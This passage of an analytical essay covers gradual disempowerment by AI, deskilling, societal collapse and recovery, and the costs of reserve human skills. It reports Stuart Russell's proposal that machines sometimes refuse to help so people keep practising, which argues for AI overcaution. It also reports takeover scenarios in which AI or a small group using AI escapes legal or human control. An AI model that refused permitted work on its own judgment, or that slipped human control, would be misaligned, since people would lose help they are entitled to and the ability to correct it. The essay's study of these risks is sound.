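In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 post about the paper, Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that a group can lose relative power without its members becoming worse off. The aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily suffer, and most other people gained. Barnett thinks people and AIs with different aims could also trade to their mutual benefit. People who could not sell their work could live on investments or government support, as retired people do. He also thinks AIs may deserve moral consideration, so their gains could count too.

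Barnett relies on law to protect people in such a world. He points out that any one person is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people do not live in constant fear that others will kill them or take their property.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, which they call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their say in where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

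The first could lead to the second. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while people's share of spending falls from 100% to 10%. People could then buy twice as much as before of anything whose supply had grown with the economy (20 × 0.1 = 2). But the supply of land would not have grown. If AI-run businesses wanted farmland for data centres and power stations, they would have nine pounds to bid for every pound people had. So Barnett could be right about manufactured goods even if people were losing the land they needed for food.

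Readers who replied to Barnett raised the related problem that AIs would eventually own nearly everything if they earned higher returns on their investments than people did. If AIs began with 1 per cent of all wealth and earned 10 per cent a year while people earned 5 per cent, and both reinvested everything, AIs would own as much as people after about 99 years. A bigger gap in returns would shorten that. Another reader doubted that human laws could bind a far more capable AI, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have used laws to keep people out of their habitats.

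The aristocrats did not stay in charge despite their property and head start, and David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, uses them as a warning. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he noted that they owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth.

The British aristocrats kept their lives and much of their land, which supports Barnett's case, but many French and Russian aristocrats lost both in revolutions. This may be partly because Britain's new factory owners wanted secure property too, and the same courts protected everyone. Law would protect people from more powerful AIs, or from the owners of those AIs, more reliably if the stronger side needed the same courts.

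*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, so an AI with the right aims might give them more effective control over their lives. It also asks whether people could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, which might not be possible after a sudden seizure of power.

They would have time only if they could tell what was going wrong and still had the power to change it. Mowshowitz supports a tax on AI revenue, to be returned to people, but he doubts human oversight would achieve much if the overseers could not follow the decisions and might lose their jobs for slowing things down. The Finnish accountants who sent off reports unchecked were already overseers of this sort, though in a much simpler job. The benefits of handing over control depend on whose aims the AI serves. An AI that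 faithfully carried out a president's wishes would increase the president's control, perhaps by reducing everyone else's.

### A tool, a supplier or a tie to the owner

In *Emile*, his 1762 book on education, the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished dependence on things from dependence on people. Things have no will, so a farmer who depends on rain may go hungry but does not have to please anyone to get it. Relying on other people puts a person under their will, which Rousseau thought corrupted master and servant alike. His remedy was law so firm that nobody could bend it, because people could then rely on it much as they rely on nature.

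By that distinction, a hospital that runs a model on its own computer depends on something close to a thing, because nobody outside can withdraw it. The model's makers still influenced its answers when they trained it. A hospital that uses the same model over the internet also depends on the company's managers, and on any government that can give them orders, as customers abroad found when Fable 5 became unavailable.

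Adam Smith observed that commerce can weaken dependence on particular people, because a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers does not depend wholly on any one of them. Similarly, a customer who can choose among many bakers does not depend on any one of them for bread. The leading AI models come from a handful of companies, so the decisions of a few people matter much more. This is a difference of degree, and competition or regulation could reduce it.

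Philosophers have also compared technology to a servant. In a story told by Hegel, a master gives orders and a servant does the work, so the servant gains the skill and the master comes to depend on the servant. Hub Zwart applied this story to people and their technology. In reply, *Hacking Technological Practices and the Vulnerability of the Modern Hero* (Coeckelbergh, 2015) suggested that people who use computers without understanding them resemble the master, and that the servants they depend on are the programmers, who have the know-how.

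Coeckelbergh also has doubts about this picture. It can make the outcome seem inevitable, though people can change how they use technology. It also treats people and technology as separate things that come into contact, when people have always made and used tools. In another 2015 paper, *The tragedy of the master*, Coeckelbergh argues that automation threatens to make people vulnerable masters, cut off from the work, more than it threatens to enslave them. But Coeckelbergh questions the language of masters and slaves, and finds it useful mainly for drawing attention to relations between people, such as who gains power and who loses work.

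Hegel's story also fits AI badly because his servant ends up with the skill. An AI company's owners and engineers control access to its models and know how to build new ones, but they cannot do most of what the models do. Someone who depends on a company's AI therefore depends on its owners for access and maintenance, but could not turn to them to do the work if the model failed.

Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that one form of disempowerment is a group of people using AI to seize power over everyone else. Throughout history, people who seized power have needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse. With capable enough AI, they might need very few.

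### Which differences are of kind

Dependence on AI can cover many tasks, spread the same mistakes widely, rely on a few suppliers and give their owners control. Dependence on people has had all of these features too, so these are differences of degree. How readily a helper gives answers depends on design and incentives. The two differences in kind are that people may stop practising a skill altogether, and that institutions may stop needing human work. Machines have already ended human practice of the skill in some trades. Institutions would stop needing human work only if AI took over most work, which has not happened.

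Making AI more accurate would not remove either of them and could make both worse, because a more reliable system gives people less reason to practise and employers less reason to hire them. The argument from control can therefore grow stronger as the argument from mistakes grows weaker.

The two also need different remedies. A government can pay people to keep practising a skill so that they can step in if the machines fail, but this does little to restore their influence while the machines are working. Half a million accountants who could all calculate depreciation by hand would still be unable to strike if no firm employed them. They would need some other source of influence over firms and the state, such as votes that count or property that the courts protect.

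## When lost skills put a whole society at risk

Paying people to practise skills that machines have taken over is worthwhile only if losing those skills could do serious harm. A whole society could suffer lasting harm in two ways. A catastrophe could destroy the technology and leave survivors who do not know how to rebuild it. Or the technology could keep running when people can no longer correct it and stopping it would do more harm than they could bear.

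Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define the worst forms of collapse and disempowerment. A collapse is irreversible if humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, even if some people survive. Disempowerment is permanent if people lose both their influence over where civilisation is heading and any realistic way to regain it, even if they remain alive and rich. A disaster that killed millions would meet neither definition if the survivors could rebuild.

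### When most people were farmers

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established social and political complexity (cited in Roman, 2023, *Theories and Models*). That complexity includes specialised occupations, central government and social ranks. Collapse in this sense therefore breaks up the division of labour, and people have to do for themselves what specialists used to do.

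Tainter argues in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and other specialists, whom everyone else has to support. These additions bring large benefits at first but smaller ones later. Eventually many people may be better off living more simply, so they have little reason to save the state when a crisis comes. But they can live more simply only if they know how.

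In the past, most people had the skills to feed themselves if their state collapsed. Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, estimates that about 90 per cent of people in the Roman Empire at its height were rural farmers, and suggests that a peasant in Spain may barely have noticed the empire's fall. Some people were better off after their state collapsed. After Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up, around 2180 BCE, commoners' tombs became richer and more numerous. In the decade after Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, deaths in childbirth fell by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent, though fewer children went to school.

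Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse. Past collapses usually hit cities harder than the countryside, and since 2007 or 2008 more than half of humanity has lived in cities. In a 2019 article for the BBC, he compared civilisation to a ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb it, so that they cannot step back down. According to his publisher, Penguin, the book concludes that a future collapse would probably be "global, swift and irreversible".

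A much smaller share of people could now teach others to farm. The Roman Empire had about nine farmers for every person who did something else, so a family that left the city could learn from its neighbours. The United States in 2000 had about one farmer for every 52 other workers.

Kemp's historical claims rest on a lot of data, including a list of more than 300 states from the past 5,000 years, which lasted 326 years on average. Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, reports that their risk of ending rose for the first 200 years and then stayed high. But these figures measure how long governments last, not what people in cities would do without shops, so the claim that city dwellers could not go back to living off the land is inferred from how people live now. Somalia is a modern case, but it is a weak test of that claim, because many Somalis kept herds or farmed and could still trade with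 the rest of the world.

### Surviving a global collapse

In a 2020 essay, Rodriguez asked whether a global collapse could lead to human extinction within a generation. In one scenario, half of humanity dies but buildings, roads and the climate are unharmed. Rodriguez doubts that food, water and power systems would then fail everywhere, but assumes for the sake of argument that they do.

Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist who modelled the loss of tools in Tasmania, makes the case for pessimism. He describes European explorers who were fit, trained and well supplied, yet died in places where local people lived comfortably. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the Inuit did.

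Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who grow most of their own food. Even if there were only one billion, half of them died and just a tenth of the survivors could keep farming, 50 million would still be feeding themselves. Others could learn from them or from books. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found nearly all the information that would have saved Henrich's explorers. Following instructions is much harder than finding them, though, as Thomas Thwaites discovered when he tried to smelt iron by an old method.

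Learners would also have what the scientist Lewis Dartnell calls a grace period, when they could live on food, fuel, tools and medicine left in shops and warehouses. Rodriguez estimates that these supplies would support billions of people for only several months to a year. In this scenario, violence and hunger might reduce four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million, and the remaining supplies could last them up to a decade or more. Most people would therefore die before they could learn to farm, though humanity would survive. Rodriguez calls the estimate very rough and says its sources are poor.

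Extinction is unlikely in this analysis because every one of many scattered groups would have to die out. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' chances are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance of extinction rises to 45 per cent because fewer groups have a chance to survive. A problem shared by all the groups would also raise it. For example, if every group planted seed saved from hybrid maize, they would all have poorer harvests in the same year.

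These calculations concern only survival, and a few thousand farming villages could survive for centuries without rebuilding industry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites Rodriguez for the view that an irrecoverable collapse, including one from which no later civilisation ever rebuilds, is extremely improbable. Rodriguez's 2020 essay does not support the part about rebuilding, because it explicitly leaves aside the chance that technology would stagnate indefinitely.

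### Rebuilding afterwards

Haydn Belfield's chapter in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse* is titled "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk". An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, so a collapse counts as existential only if the survivors die out or never recover.

Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014) explains how survivors of a collapse could move from scavenging to purifying water, making soap, farming, doing basic chemistry and generating electricity. Dartnell doubts that ordinary libraries would be enough, since few books explain a process starting from raw materials and much practical know-how was never in them. But survivors could avoid many of history's mistakes. For example, knowing that germs cause disease would give them a reason to boil water and wash their hands, even if they could not make a microscope. However, earlier generations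 have already burned the coal and oil that were easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution would have to rely more on charcoal, water and wind.

In 1848 the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for optimism, that countries recover quickly from war because the people who are left have "the same skill and knowledge which they had before" and can replace what the enemy destroyed. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found evidence for this in Japan, where most of the cities bombed in the Second World War had returned to their old place in the ranking of cities by size within about 15 years. Wealth also helps. Matthew Kahn, another economist, compared dozens of countries and found that rich ones have as many natural disasters as poor ones but suffer fewer deaths. In all these cases the rest of the world could send food, money and machines, but nobody could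 do so after a global collapse.

Mill's argument also requires enough skilled people to survive. Suppose a catastrophe kills 90 per cent of the population at random. A trade with 500 practitioners would have about 50 left. In a trade with five, the chance that all of them died would be 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Modern societies have so many nurses, farmers, electricians and mechanics that they would be very unlikely to lose these skills completely. They are more vulnerable where only a handful of people, perhaps all in one city, know how to make a part that many machines need.

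Written records could fill some of these gaps. They are most useful when somebody who knows the trade can interpret them, and even then they can omit something vital. The staff who revived Fogbank found that its records left out an impurity the material needed. Survivors would also have to feed themselves while they learnt, and harvests might be a third to a half smaller without industrial inputs.

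A permanent loss of industry looks unlikely if many regions keep some specialists, tools and food. Rebuilding can then start in several places at once, and people elsewhere can copy whichever attempt succeeds.

### Machines that nobody understands

The English novelist E. M. Forster imagined the second route in his 1909 short story "The Machine Stops". People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. The engineers who built the Machine left full instructions, but each of their successors has learnt only one portion, and there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". When the music begins to jar and the air turns foul, people complain, then get used to it. They learn too late that the repair equipment is also failing. The Machine stops and they die, though a few people are living on the surface without it.

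Forster's characters follow both routes in turn. For years they cannot correct the Machine, and then they cannot live without it. Their ignorance also comes from ordinary specialisation, since each worker knows only one part of the Machine well.

Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, uses the story to illustrate *enfeeblement*, a broad decline in humanity's ability to run its own affairs because machines run them instead. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent. That is about ten years for each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. Every generation has to learn again, and Russell thinks people have made the effort mainly because society would otherwise fall apart. If machines remove that need, he expects the habit of learning to decay rapidly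 unless people act to preserve it. He would like machines to sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually refuse to tie a child's shoelaces.

This is an argument about incentives, and a short story cannot confirm it. People do learn some things that machines do better. Chess, for example, is still popular decades after computers began to beat the world champion. But people learn chess for pleasure, and few are likely to learn sewage treatment for that reason.

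*The Comfort Trap*, a forum post, gives a simple model of skill loss. Each day a person loses a fraction *d* of their remaining skill by delegating work and regains a fraction *g* of what is missing by practising. Loss and gain balance when the remaining skill is *g*/(*g* + *d*) of its peak. If *d* is 3 per cent and *g* is 1 per cent, a quarter of the skill remains. Doubling *g* raises that to 40 per cent.

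The post presents these numbers as an illustration, and they make skill fade far too quickly. Without practice, half the skill would be gone in 23 days, whereas people in the pooled experiments on movement skills took six months or more to lose that much. The model is more useful for showing that a little regular practice stops the decline at some level above zero.

### When stopping costs too much

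Grey and Segerie classify enfeeblement as a systemic risk because it can arise from the way society uses AI, even if no single system misbehaves. Operators may leave a system on because they decide they cannot do without it, even if it would not resist being turned off. The introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview gives the present-day example of a company that may keep running a recommendation algorithm because it makes money, even though the algorithm is bad for society.

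When people lose the skill to do a job without an AI system, switching the system off becomes more expensive. Suppose that a city's benefits office uses an AI system whose mistakes do £10 million of damage a year. If the office switches it off, late payments and extra work cost £4 million a month until the staff can take over. If that takes three months, switching off costs £12 million and pays for itself in about 14 months. If the staff have lost the skill and need three years, it costs £144 million and takes more than 14 years to pay for itself. A mayor who faces an election in two years would then probably leave the system on, even though its mistakes do just as much damage as in the first case.

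Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that removing an AI system does not restore the human ability it displaced, because staff may have left and working methods have changed to suit the machine. His evidence for this is thin. He cites Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, but acknowledges that nobody has published an account of how it affected recruiters' judgement. His other main case, a Dutch algorithm that helped officials wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of benefit fraud, is well documented. But the recorded effects are debt, delayed compensation and the fall of a government, not a loss of officials' ability to assess claims. His evidence of skill loss itself comes from earlier work, including the study of the Finnish accountants.

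Sienicki and Sienicki include human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough, but they also insist that delegating work does not prove permanent disempowerment. People may still have the right to decide, other systems to use and institutions that can change the arrangement. The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that a government could still have a leading model switched off within hours. No society has yet been unable to stop an AI system it wanted to stop, so the second route and gradual disempowerment are both forecasts.

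### When a reserve of skill is worth its cost

People who can still do the work by hand help with both routes, since they can take over after a disaster and make it cheaper to switch a faulty system off. They also cost money every year, including all the years in which nobody needs them. As a first approximation, a reserve is worth having if its yearly cost, *c*, is less than the yearly chance of failure, *p*, multiplied by the loss it would prevent:

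*c* < *p* × (loss without the reserve − loss with it)

Suppose software runs a city's water supply and has a 1 per cent chance each year of a long failure. Without anyone who can run the pumps by hand, the failure would cost £1,000 million. With a trained reserve, it would cost £400 million. The reserve would save £600 million if the software failed, so it is worth up to £6 million a year (0.01 × £600 million), which would pay for 100 people at £60,000 each.

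The answer depends heavily on *p*, which is hard to estimate for rare events. At 0.2 per cent the reserve would be worth £1.2 million a year, and at 3 per cent it would be worth £18 million. Ten years without a failure would do little to narrow the estimate, because the chance of such a run is 90 per cent if the yearly chance of failure is 1 per cent and still 74 per cent if it is 3 per cent. The reserve may also fail when the city needs it, and if it has only an even chance of working, its value falls by half.

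This test is too strict for disasters that leave people hungry, since a loaf matters far more to someone with no other food. It also fails if the possible loss includes humanity's whole future. Almost any probability above zero would then justify almost any expense, and the result would depend on a number nobody knows.

### Why firms keep too little in reserve

A firm compares the cost of a reserve with its own losses, but customers and neighbours usually bear part of the damage. If the water company would bear only a quarter of the £600 million, it would pay at most £1.5 million a year for a reserve. It would refuse one that cost £4 million, although the city would gain from it. A rival that kept no reserve could also charge less and win the contract.

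Making the company liable for all the damage might not solve this. If the company were worth £200 million, a failure costing either £400 million or £1,000 million would bankrupt it. Its owners would lose £200 million in both cases, so the reserve would save them nothing.

AI companies have even less reason to pay to maintain their customers' skills. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) see no economic incentive for these companies to address deskilling, especially if the remedy is to encourage people to use AI less. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss relevant work, and much of the research on deskilling appears in medical and management journals, but the result suggests that the people who build AI give the problem little attention.

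Governments could pay for reserves out of taxes or require firms to keep them, as aviation regulators require simulator practice. But governments also have weak incentives, because today's voters bear the cost and the benefit may come decades later or never. For the most extreme cases, 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their country probably no longer exists.

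### Stocks, drills, reserve staff and several suppliers

Societies can prepare in several ways, which protect against different kinds of failure:

| Preparation | What it provides | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Goods that people can use immediately | The failure outlasts them, or people need a service that nobody can store |
| Drills | Practice for people who already have the skill, and early warning of gaps | The failure is one nobody rehearsed, or the staff never learnt the skill |
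| Reserve staff | People who can do the work indefinitely and teach others | There are too few of them, or they have had no real work to practise on |
| Several suppliers | A quick replacement at little extra cost | One cause stops them all, or the others have no spare capacity |

Drills are often the cheapest option. If 1,000 employees who earn £60,000 each spend two of their 220 working days a year on manual practice, the drills cost about £550,000 in wages, less than a tenth of the cost of 100 full-time reserve staff. Drills work only while most of the employees have learnt to do the job by hand.

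A second supplier gives less protection when both suppliers can fail from the same cause. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If half of each supplier's failures come from a shared cause, both will fail about once in 200 years. The second supplier then only halves the risk, however well each is run.

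Stocks and reserve staff work best together, because stocks give the staff time to train more people. If a region needs 3,000 workers to replace a failed system, and each skilled person can train five others a year who then become teachers themselves, the region would have enough workers after about 1.9 years if it started with 100 skilled people, or about 3.2 years if it started with ten. Larger stocks might cover the extra 1.3 years. If no skilled people were left, training could not begin until somebody had worked out the job again from records.
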